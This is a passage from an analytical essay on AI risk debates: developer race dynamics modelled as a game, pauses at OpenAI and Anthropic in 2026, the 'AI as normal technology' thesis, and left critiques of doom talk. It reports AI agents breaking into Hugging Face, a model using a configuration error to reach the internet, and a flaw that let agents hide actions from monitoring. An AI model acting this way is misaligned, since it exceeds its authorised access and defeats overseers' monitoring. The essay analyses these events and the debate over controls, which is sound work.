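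The theory also has statistical support. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad examined about two centuries of data and found that countries adopt new technology faster when power is spread among more states, which intensifies competition between them. They attribute this to governments' fear of attack or coercion. Their evidence mostly concerns countries adopting technology invented elsewhere, so it supports the idea that useful AI would spread quickly better than the idea that somebody must invent superintelligence.

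Selection also works only after a society has adopted a bad technology. That society could then lose to societies that had refused it, and others could learn from its failure. If one country built a misaligned superintelligence that killed everyone, no rival would survive to benefit from having refused. Competition could therefore push states towards such a system even though none of them would gain from it.

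If Dafoe is right, the development claim depends on political economy. Competition pushes societies towards powerful technology, and people can change the terms on which they compete. Governments do this routinely within their own borders, with laws like the one the potters asked for in 1863. But no government can pass such a law for the whole world, so military competition is much harder to change than commercial competition. Mechanize's founders treat incentives as if they were as fixed as the laws of physics, but incentives depend partly on legislation, which parliaments can change.

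### A race between two developers

A simple invented game shows how this could work. Two developers of advanced AI each choose either to hold, waiting until they know how to make their next system safe, or to race. The numbers represent how good each outcome is for a developer, all things considered.

| The developer's choice | Its rival holds | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |
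| Race, with an expected penalty | 2.4 | 0.4 |

Without a penalty, each developer does better by racing, whatever the rival does. Racing is worth 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. Even developers who are neither greedy nor stupid therefore race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held.

Now suppose a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 on any developer that races, and catches offenders 80% of the time. The expected penalty is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so racing is now worth 2.4 if the rival holds and 0.4 if the rival races. Holding is better in both cases, so both developers hold and get 3 each. Changing the rules therefore changes the outcome, even with the same technology and the same developers.

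The penalty works because the expected penalty is larger than the 1 a developer gains by racing. If racing alone were worth 11 instead of 4, a developer would gain 8 by breaking the rules while its rival held, and the penalty would have to exceed 10 at the same rate of detection. Mechanize's founders believe that the prize for advanced AI is enormous, and if they are right, a small fine would not deter developers.

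Developers could also restrain each other without a regulator if they played the game repeatedly. Suppose each holds back as long as the other does, but races in every round after the other breaks the agreement. A developer that breaks it gains 1 immediately and then loses 1 in every later round, because it gets 2 instead of 3. It therefore has no net gain if it expects at least one more round. Recursive self-improvement threatens this arrangement, because a developer might think that the first to achieve it would win permanently, leaving no later rounds.

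The game also changes if a developer fears that its own system might kill it, because racing alone might then be worth only 2.5 instead of 4. The developer would then race only if it expected its rival to race. Such developers need mutual trust more than they need a penalty. Coxon said staff at Anthropic believed nobody else would act responsibly, which fits this version of the game at least as well as the first.

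People inside the industry clearly think they are in such a game. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the letter that AI company employees signed in July, refers to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The letter is good evidence of how they see their situation, though they may overestimate what a company would lose by waiting.

Somebody has to detect violations and punish them. The US government could do both for American companies, because it has authority over them and the largest data centres are easy to find, though it is harder to know what happens inside them. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed measuring pace by having companies publish how well their models predict text during training (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #196*). Such numbers would be useful only if outsiders could check them. No authority exists above both the United States and China, so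 each would have to be able to inspect the other and threaten something the other cares about.

### The pauses of 2026

The leading American companies provided a partial test in 2026. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles dangerous models, and dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the revised policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. This matches the game's prediction of how a developer will behave when nobody punishes racing.

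Over the summer, accidents made OpenAI and Anthropic more cautious. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards, on hold for longer. It restarted the largest of them on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI later wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic, which had found break-ins by its own models, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

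In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after teams of OpenAI's own agents had tried to break out of their restricted environments and the company had fixed the flaws they found. METR and Redwood Research had separately found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, so even evaluators with unusual access relied partly on the company's word.

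Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its leading model, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests. Giving up a finished product looks more like restraint than a two-week pause does, but OpenAI continued the series, and *AI #196* notes that it had released a newer version, Astra 6.2, by 26 November.

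Meanwhile, executives were asking for rules that would bind everyone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on 12 September. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with him that development needed to slow down. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, cautioned that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. One was President Donald Trump, the person best placed to penalize American companies. The Associated Press reported at the end of the month that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI.

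Anthropic did not slow down at once. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported on 5 November a group's claim that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. This behaviour doesn't show whether its chief executive meant what he wrote, though critics may see hypocrisy in it. In the game, a developer that sincerely prefers a world in which everyone holds will still race until the others agree to stop.

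Then, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January, which the game does not predict. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports his statement that no accident had caused the delay. The company wanted stronger safeguards first, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety, security and related work. Amodei said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. No law required these steps, and no rival had promised to wait.

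The delay is evidence that companies have more freedom than the simplest account of the race implies, but Anthropic could delay more easily than most. It had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market 11 days earlier, and its smaller research projects continued. A company may also be able to make up six weeks of lost time. Amodei himself didn't think voluntary measures were enough and asked Congress for legislation. His request included what Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, which presupposes that somebody will build one.

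All of these were delays. Lasting restraint would mean that companies able to build a more powerful system went without it for years, even after a rival gave them a reason to continue. That hasn't happened, so the events of 2026 don't refute Mechanize's founders, who accept that people can delay a technology. Those events don't confirm their prediction either, because no government has yet tried to impose a lasting halt. A harder test would come in January 2027 if Anthropic were still dissatisfied with its safeguards and a competitor had just released a clearly better model.

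## Whether capability or adoption sets the pace

Even if companies keep building more capable systems, the effects on everyone else depend on how quickly people put those systems to use. Two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, the Princeton University computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a rival account in which adoption sets the pace. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades while people stayed in charge of them, and they expect the same of AI.

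Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* explicitly rejects technological determinism, especially the idea of AI as an agent in determining its own future. But they reject the claim that technology determines its social effects much more firmly than the claim that it develops by its own logic. They accept that AI's capabilities are likely to keep increasing, and they find capabilities easier to predict than social consequences. Their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, gives the example of Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like. They call his forecasts of the technology eerily accurate, but say his forecasts of its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he has conceded.

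### From a model to a changed workplace

Kapoor and Narayanan divide technical change into invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces a new method, innovation turns it into a product, and diffusion spreads the product into use, which requires changes in work and institutions. In a World Bank talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption by individuals and later adaptation by organisations and laws. He identifies a separate measure and separate obstacles for each stage.

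| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials with working professionals | A product has to work reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning takes time and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

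Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but a lawyer's job is not to answer exam questions. A model may also be able to do a task without doing it reliably, and few people would keep using a food delivery app that delivered the right meal only 80% of the time.

Developers usually make a product more reliable by learning from its failures. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the outside world limits how fast developers can do this. AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours because a lost game did no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but it took more than two decades because a driving mistake can kill someone.

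They also warn against confusing access with use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. But their guide reports that use of these models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began switching between models automatically. Some barriers to adoption therefore come from awkward design, which a company can fix quickly.

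### Electricity in the factory

Narayanan's main historical comparison is the electrification of factories. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network. Factories then typically ran on a single large steam engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts turning at the same speed. Builders stacked the floors around the engine, and the position of the shafts determined where the machines went.

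The economic historian Paul David (1990) found that in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Both figures took roughly two more decades to reach 50%. By 1930, half a century after the first generating stations, electricity provided 80% of factory power, according to *Gains from factory electrification* (2025).

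*The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David's explanation that the old factories still worked, so replacing them did not pay. Many owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. The large gains came in the 1920s with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor and let managers arrange machines in the order of the work. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) concludes that saving energy mattered less than getting more output from the same workers and equipment. Productivity grew faster in the 1920s than in the 1910s in 13 of the 14 major branches of American manufacturing.

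David also mentions that far-sighted engineers had foreseen these changes by 1900. Owners had money tied up in factory buildings that still earned a profit, and better advice would not have changed that. This is a problem for anyone who expects a superintelligence to transform the economy at once.

However, an office can run AI on the computers it already has, without altering the building. Electricity also became much cheaper over the period, so part of the delay was due to the technology itself. Electrification is good evidence that adoption can lag far behind invention, but it does not show that AI will take 40 years to be adopted.

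### Capability and power

Kapoor and Narayanan think debates about superintelligence confuse capability with power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. A program may be able to run a power station better than any engineer, but it has no power over the station until somebody connects it to the controls. In their view, people became powerful by using tools, and AI is another tool. They therefore compare AI alone with people who use AI, and see no useful sense in which AI is the more intelligent.

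Their guide argues that an AI could not remove the limits on its power just by improving its own design, because those limits are mostly outside the system, in the access that people grant it. Companies have a commercial reason to keep those limits, since a system that misreads instructions loses them money. A firm would want to see an AI succeed at less important decisions before trusting it with important ones.

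Regulated institutions are more careful still. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most relied on statistical methods several decades old. One reason is that newer tools can fail in practice. A tool from the software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

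They conclude that people can control advanced AI without first aligning it. Operators can test a system before use, watch it while it runs, and give it only the access its task requires. A system might behave well in testing in order to misbehave later, but they consider even this an engineering problem. Their claim about control is much bolder than the one about slow adoption, and it needs separate evidence.

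### What "normal" assumes

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, replies that the boldest adopters set the pace, not the most cautious ones. Hospitals may spend years choosing a sepsis tool, but the paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their hospitals. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer an American Medical Association survey, in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, one percentage point more than in 2023. The questions were different, so both figures may be right.

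The group's stronger argument is that its scenario requires only a few adopters: AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. In 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Average adoption across the economy is a poor guide to adoption by such organisations. If one of them gained a very capable system, it could also use that system to overcome obstacles elsewhere, for example by persuading officials to relax a rule.

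*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 online essay, objects to comparing AI with electricity at all, because neither electricity nor the internet could pursue an aim of its own. Anyone who uses such technologies as a guide to AI has already assumed that AI will remain a tool, which doom writers dispute.

The essay similarly objects to comparing AI with people who use AI, because every improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the people using it, so the AI can never pull ahead. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, he promoted teams of one person and one computer, and argued that they could beat the strongest computer playing alone. By about 2013, the person no longer added anything. A player who copies the computer's moves is still as strong as the computer, but has no influence on the game.

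Kapoor and Narayanan reply that chess is unusual because fast calculation decides it, whereas many real tasks involve so much chance that skilled people are already close to the best possible result. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The online essay describes both predictions as nearly refuted. It cites an extrapolation by the Forecasting Research Institute in which language models match the best human forecasters by mid-2027, and an experiment in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, usually persuaded people better than human debaters did. But neither prediction has clearly failed, because matching the best forecasters is not outperforming them, and people can change their minds in a debate without acting against their own interests.

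The argument about control can fairly be charged with assuming its conclusion, because ordinary safeguards may not work against a system that is trying to get around them. The charge is weaker against the argument about diffusion, because licensing rules, habits and money tied up in old equipment slow a firm's adoption of AI whether or not the software has aims of its own.

### Mathematics, firms and software

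Recent figures fit the expected gap between capability and adoption well. Epoch AI compiled FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best AI score on it was about 5% in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026.

The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problems between the two tests after finding errors in 42% of FrontierMath as a whole. But even if the same share of Tier 4 was faulty, and every fault had kept the 2025 model from getting a correct answer, its true score would have been only about 47%, so the corrections cannot explain most of the rise.

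Over a similar period, the share of US firms using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, according to Census figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August. If that pace continued, half of all firms would be using AI in early 2031. This would be much faster than factory electrification, although a firm counts as a user long before it has reorganised its work. New technologies also tend to spread slowly at first and then faster, so AI may reach half of all firms sooner than 2031.

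The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Writing code was evidently only one of the limits on how much useful software people got. Because programming is among the easiest kinds of work to bring AI into, the result is good evidence against expecting sudden growth in the rest of the economy.

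Employment has followed a similar course so far. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously do better within five years. Narayanan points out that forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) asks whether AI is normal. In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan note that Thompson agrees with them about jobs. Unemployment was below 5%, economic growth was about average, and employment and wages were rising even in some occupations that seemed easy to automate. Copywriters and translators are exceptions and have already lost a substantial number of jobs.

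This is good evidence against predictions that AI will soon put most office workers out of a job, but much weaker evidence about its eventual effect, because slow changes can be very large. Electricity gradually transformed manufacturing, and workers could still lose much of their bargaining power as AI gradually spreads. Slow diffusion does give people time to retrain, organise and change the law.

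### Where the barriers are lowest

An AI laboratory can use its own model without waiting for customers, persuading a hospital board or applying for a licence. Its staff understand the technology unusually well, and they can test much of what it produces by running the code. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra questions Arvind Narayanan about the limits that the outside world places on AI development. A travel-booking agent has to make mistakes with real travellers, who may not want to be test subjects. When a research agent writes a faulty program, the laboratory usually loses only some computing time.

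AI research is still harder to practise than chess, because a large training run occupies expensive chips for weeks, however quickly someone thought of the idea. Kapoor and Narayanan add that more research does not always produce more new ideas. They cite a study by Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas had more difficulty gaining recognition in fields that published more papers.

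Anthropic's figures show rapid adoption of Claude but a smaller effect on the speed of research. Within months, Claude came to "lead" 26% of the company's AI research, by its own ratings, but Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress.

These findings are compatible. Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI does 26 days' worth of the work instantly while the rest takes as long as before. The project takes 74 days, so research runs about 1.35 times as fast. In general, if AI removes a fraction *p* of the time, research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*), so AI must remove half the time to double the speed.

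Under the same formula, a modest effect now is little reassurance about later. If AI removed 90% of the time research takes, research would run ten times as fast, and at 99%, a hundred times as fast. Most of the acceleration comes when few human steps are left. Those last steps may be the hardest to automate, and waiting for chips could keep *p* well below 90%.

Anthropic's 26% also doesn't measure *p* directly, because it is a share of the work rather than of the time, and supervising Claude takes time too. But agents may run useful experiments that people would never have got round to, which would speed up research more than the formula implies. To measure the actual speedup, outsiders would need to know how long comparable projects took before and after the change.

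Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to take over research gradually, with no single moment when it starts to improve itself. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but replies that continuous progress can still be very fast. Surveys of ordinary firms cannot settle this disagreement, since both sides expect most firms to be slow to adopt AI.

### Danger before deployment

According to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the benefits and risks of AI arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. The attack on Hugging Face is a counterexample if "deploy" means releasing a product, because OpenAI was still testing the agents when they broke in, and no customer had adopted them. A defender could reasonably say that OpenAI deployed the agents as soon as it gave them tools and let them run, but then deployment can happen inside a laboratory on the day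 a model is ready, without decades of diffusion first.

In their May 2026 reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan accepted a similar point about criminals, writing that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. The same is true of a misaligned system that escapes from a test. They also say that their arguments about the economy and about safety are largely separate, so a reader can accept one without the other. Their answer to a danger inside a laboratory therefore depends on control, regardless of how quickly organisations adopt AI.

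The events of 2026 gave that answer mixed support. OpenAI's failures involved isolation and monitoring, which are ordinary engineering problems, and the company repaired the flaws it found. It also shelved a finished model that did not reliably stay within its limits, as one would expect if poorly controlled AI is bad business. But its controls had failed more than once, and a company racing its competitors has reasons to accept risks that a hospital would refuse.

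The AI Futures Project thinks such controls can work while systems are close to human ability, and could give researchers time to develop better methods, but doubts that they would hold against something far more capable. It compares the problem to that of the CIA, which has excellent computer security and still needs to know whether its own employees are working for Russia. No one has tested controls against a superintelligence, so the evidence from 2026 cannot show whether this doubt is justified. In a footnote to their guide, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. Such self-improvement would happen inside a laboratory, possibly well before most firms had changed how they work.

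## Whether fear of AI is fear of capitalism

Some critics on the left accept that a machine could pursue one goal regardless of the harm and ruin the world, but they think the profit-seeking company already fits that description. In their view, people who fear a runaway superintelligence are blaming a machine for what capitalism does. Their argument draws on Marx's idea of fetishism, in which people mistake a social relation for a power of a thing.

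One of Marx's examples in *Capital* was a coat that exchanges for 20 yards of linen. Marx thought the coat's value came from how a tailor's work compares with a weaver's, in a society where people who never meet work for one another through the market. But the coat seems to have value in the same way that it has weight. He borrowed the word "fetishism" from descriptions of religions in which people worship objects they have made.

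When a manager lowers a courier's rate and the app applies it, the courier might say that the app has cut his pay. He has some reason to say this, since he deals with the app every day and has no way to argue with the manager. Marx also thought that fetishism had a real basis, because people under capitalism do depend on prices that no individual sets, and they still have to pay the rent even if they understand this.

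### The strawberry picker

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) argued that Silicon Valley, in imagining destructive AI, had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI whose task is to pick strawberries and which keeps redesigning itself to pick more, until it destroys civilisation and covers the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang had found it odd that a machine clever enough to do this would never consider whether it was a good idea, but then he realised that companies behave the same way. The people who run them can consider this, but the market does not reward them for it. Uber, for example, wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings.

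Chiang did not accuse the doomsayers of lying. He pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg would gain as much as anyone from distracting the public with a distant threat, yet was fairly relaxed about AI. Chiang wanted more restraint from companies, not an end to capitalism.

Chiang later made the point more general, telling Ezra Klein in an interview that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it (quoted in Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*). His 2023 New Yorker essay, "Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?", compared AI to the management consultants whom executives hire partly to have someone else to blame for layoffs. The disaster he feared was companies using AI to wreck the environment and the working class for the benefit of shareholders.

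Chiang's 2023 argument is better than his 2017 one. In 2017 he treated the strawberry picker as a stand-in for a company, so his case depended on a guess about how technologists think. In 2023 he described something companies could do with real software, and one can check whether they do it.

### Owners, professionals and workers

In *Why We Fear AI* (2025), cognitive scientist Hagen Blix and industry AI researcher Ingeborg Glimmer expand on Chiang's remark. They add that capitalism threatens people differently depending on their class, so the same nightmare about AI may frighten them for different reasons.

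Blix and Glimmer begin with what they call the will of capital. They write that an oil well can extract oil as a piece of technology but must extract it as capital. In Convergence's *Why We Fear AI w/ Hagen Blix*, Blix imagines that the head of ExxonMobil decides to leave the oil in the ground. The share price falls, the shareholders vote him out, and his successor resumes drilling. The pressure to drill would remain even if every manager and shareholder were replaced, so it looks like somebody's will but belongs to no one in particular. The critic Mark Fisher argued that even people who know no one is in charge of capitalism cannot really think of it that way. Chatbots cause a similar illusion, because people automatically look for intentions behind words. Blix and Glimmer suspect that people merge the two illusions and imagine a talking machine with the will of capital, and they read the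 paperclip story this way.

Owners and chief executives can experience the drive for profit as their own will, as long as they serve it. Blix guesses that most of them would prefer a habitable planet but can't imagine giving up their wealth, so catastrophe seems inevitable to them, and a story in which a machine causes it feels true.

Professionals are in a more awkward position. AI researchers live well from their expertise, but one who worries about being fired for discussing risks openly will feel the profit motive as a limit on their freedom. Artists, teachers and therapists also face what Blix calls deskilling, by which he means that employers no longer have to pay for a skill, whether or not the worker still has it. Suppose a machinist earns $30 an hour and makes one part an hour. A machine that doubles his output cuts the labour cost of each part to $15. So does a machine that lets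 someone paid $15 an hour make the part at the old speed, but this second machine also takes away the skilled machinist's bargaining power.

Lower-ranking workers already take orders from machines. Amazon uses video software in its warehouses to score how quickly and how well people shelve goods, and workers can lose their jobs over a bad score. The scores still go to a manager, and the software serves Amazon's interests, but workers experience it as a machine having power over them.

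The account of warehouse workers is the most convincing, because what they fear exists. Blix's account of professionals relies on the example of computer-controlled machine tools, although Adler and Borys found that these tended to raise the skills workers needed. Blix's claim is about pay and bargaining power, so this finding doesn't refute it, but he would need evidence about machinists' wages to support it. The account of owners is mostly guesswork about their feelings.

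### A critic from the left

The sharpest review came from another Marxist, Villarreal (2025). *Pre-Digestion of the Status Quo* calls the book about as good as left-wing theory of this kind is likely to get, but objects to much of it.

Blix and Glimmer argue that professionals fear AI because it threatens their place in the hierarchy. They note that Amazon automated supervising the shelf-stackers before it managed to automate the stacking, because supervising was easier. They say the supervising machine is the one that reminds people of Skynet, the hostile computer in the *Terminator* films, because people near the top dread being treated like those at the bottom. Villarreal doubts that this is what frightens people. He points to the comments under videos of Boston Dynamics' walking robots, which do physical tasks and supervise nobody. In his view, people fear general abilities that anybody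 could use for any purpose, and more dexterous robots make them more anxious. Online comments are weak evidence, but a survey of different occupations could settle the disagreement.

He also rejects their comparison between AI training and enclosure, the conversion of common land into private property. The text that companies train on usually remains available to everyone, and anyone can download many of the models. He also disagrees that AI can only make workers more ignorant and powerless. With a chatbot's help, he wrote a useful program within days in a language he hardly knew.

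Villarreal's most damaging complaint is that the book never takes the doom writers' reasoning seriously, though they have produced many essays and videos explaining why they expect AI to escape human control. He writes that the people who developed these ideas nearly 20 years ago were socially isolated teenagers on internet forums, not ambitious professionals with a status to protect. He wants the left to study the technology's "autonomous logic", which is an unusual thing for a Marxist to ask of critics of technological determinism.

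### The argument in steps

Neither Chiang nor Blix and Glimmer set their case out formally, but it can be put in five steps:

1. Doom stories describe a machine that pursues one goal whatever the cost.
2. Companies already behave like this, because markets remove managers who don't.
3. AI has no aims or power of its own, only those that owners and markets give it.
4. People who fear the machine are therefore really afraid of capitalism.
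5. So the danger is capitalism and not superintelligence.

Blix and Glimmer suspect that fear of AI is linked to fear of capitalism, but they accept that AI also has properties of its own as a tool. Chiang goes further, saying the fears reflect technologists' inability to value moderation and not a real threat.

The capitalist firm closely resembles the paperclip maximiser, but it is a poor match for gradual disempowerment, in which no single machine pursues anything to extremes. Blix and Glimmer compare the paperclip story to "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which a boy enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. Most people know the tale from Goethe or Disney, but the Greek writer Lucian told a version in the second century. People feared tools that obey too literally long before there were capitalists, so capitalism may explain why the story grips modern audiences but can't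 be the origin of the fear.

Companies are also less single-minded than the argument requires. In 2021 a small investment fund, Engine No. 1, won three seats on ExxonMobil's board after complaining that the company was too slow to prepare for a world that used less oil. This complicates Blix's example only slightly, because the fund argued that the change would be good for returns, and ExxonMobil kept expanding its oil production. Villarreal objects more broadly that capitalists can decide together to invest less where competition is weak, and he thinks they have done so since about 1979.

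Institutions without a profit motive can be just as destructive. After the Second World War, Soviet whaling fleets secretly killed about 180,000 more whales than they reported, largely to meet production targets, even though the country had little demand for whale meat. That is hard to explain as a form of capitalism. The common factor seems to be rewarding people for meeting a crude target, which both markets and planning ministries can do.

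The most important claim is that AI has no power of its own. John Bellamy Foster defends it in "The Fetishism of AI" (Monthly Review, May 2026). He blames fetishism for the belief that AI's expansion is unstoppable, much as Dean does in *The inevitability fetish*. Foster relies on the researcher Kate Crawford, who uses "enchanted determinism" for the view that AI is both magical and able to predict everyday life with certainty. Crawford calls the hope that AI will solve every problem and the fear that it is the greatest peril "metaphysical twins", because both leave out who builds the systems and whom they serve. The people left out include workers in Kenya who in 2022 earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of child abuse and other violence so that ChatGPT would not repeat them. Richard Kirk of UCLA similarly argues that people treat AI as autonomous although it depends on human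 labour.

The critics are right that AI is a product of human labour, but that does not mean it has no effects of its own. People also build dams, and a dam that bursts will flood the valley whoever owns it. A banknote, by contrast, would buy nothing if everyone stopped accepting it. To call a fear of AI fetishism, a critic has to show that the AI's power depends on people's acceptance in the same way. That is plausible for the software in Amazon's warehouses, which could not fire anyone if managers ignored its scores, but much less so for agents that break into another company's computers against instructions.

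Blix says in Convergence that economists describe social arrangements that people could change, while climate scientists describe physics. Society can decide to emit less carbon dioxide but can't decide that the gas will stop warming the atmosphere. The race between AI companies is a social arrangement that people could change, but instrumental convergence, if it is true of trained systems, is like the physics in that society can't decide to make it false.

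Foster does not keep to his own principle. He predicts that AI systems will consume themselves as developers train them on more and more text that earlier systems wrote, and he attributes this partly to "their own inner technological logic". This is the kind of effects claim he objects to in others. There is little sign of this self-consumption so far, since the leading models improved greatly in the months after his essay appeared.

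The argument that fear of AI comes from capitalism because the feared AI resembles capitalism is weaker still. *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Scott Alexander's reply to Chiang on Slate Star Codex, compares it to arguing that because film stars often warn about global warming, global warming is only a projection of Hollywood's guilt over sexual harassment. Alexander, a psychiatrist, adds that amateurs who look for projection tend to miss real dangers. When a patient says her husband hates their children, they may decide that she secretly hates the children herself, and then learn that he has been abusing them.

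He also disputes Chiang's history. The modern argument came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky, and technology billionaires took it up later. Some of those who now make it are also well aware of capitalism. Outside Anthropic's headquarters, Coxon complained about for-profit companies, so he can't be said to have disguised a fear of capitalism as a fear of machines.

The origin of a belief matters when there is little other evidence for it. Hubinger's estimate of the risk rests on his own judgement, so it is reasonable to ask what in his work or surroundings might have raised or lowered it. But anyone can check the argument that a coffee-fetching robot has a reason to disable its off switch, whatever the motives of the person who thought of it.

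The likeness between firms and superintelligence can support the doom writers as easily as their critics. Alexander observes that a fusion power station would resemble a star, but that doesn't mean such a station can never be built. If anything, stars are evidence that fusion works. Similarly, if capital is a badly aimed optimiser, then badly aimed optimisers exist. Chiang found it ironic that people hoped to give AI good values after failing to do so with Facebook and Amazon. A doom writer could use the same failure as evidence that the problem is hard, since companies at least consist of people who understand what other people want.

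### Companies and AI systems compared

However, companies have not destroyed humanity, perhaps because they differ from AI in important ways. The novelist Charles Stross has called them "slow AI", but speed is only one of the differences.

| | A large company | An AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Takes weeks or years over big decisions, because people have to meet and agree | Can finish many computer tasks in minutes, but physical work still takes time |
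| Copying | Has to hire and train new staff | Can run as thousands of copies, if there are enough chips |
| Human staff | Cannot act without them | Needs people for chips, power and repairs, but not for each decision |
| Law | Courts can fine it or break it up | Courts can punish its owner, but not the system |

A company's dependence on its staff may be the most important restraint on it. In 2017 the US Defense Department began Project Maven, which used AI to search drone videos, and Google took part. According to Janata Weekly, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter demanding that the company cancel the contract, and Google announced in 2018 that it would not renew it. Employees can also leak documents, strike or go to the police. If OpenAI had asked 700 people to break into Hugging Face, there would have been a considerable risk of one of them warning somebody, but the company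 took days to find out what its agents had done.

The law restrains companies but also strengthens them. Blix and Glimmer point out that American law treats companies as persons, and that the Supreme Court extended their right to free speech in 2010 in *Citizens United*, a case about political spending. Courts can still fine a company or break it up, as the Supreme Court did with Standard Oil in 1911. These threats work because a company needs property and customers. A fine would not deter an AI system that had escaped from its owner, though it would also lack the land, bank accounts and lobbyists that make large companies powerful.

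Societies have survived companies, but this is only modest comfort about AI, because companies are optimisers that are slow, staffed by people and subject to the courts. Companies that replaced most of their staff with AI would lose some of these restraints, which makes Chiang's 2023 worry more serious. That worry applies even if no machine ever develops an aim of its own.

The analogy with capitalism is most useful for explaining who builds AI and for what purpose. Investors pay for systems that replace workers and carry out long tasks because they expect to sell them. But the analogy doesn't refute the prediction that such a system would resist correction. A public laboratory that used the same training methods for another purpose would still have to test whether its system resisted correction.

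## Whether doom talk serves the AI industry

A company can profit from a fear whether or not the fear is justified. Some critics think the AI industry profits from talk of extinction, but they make four different charges, each of which needs different evidence.

| Charge | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
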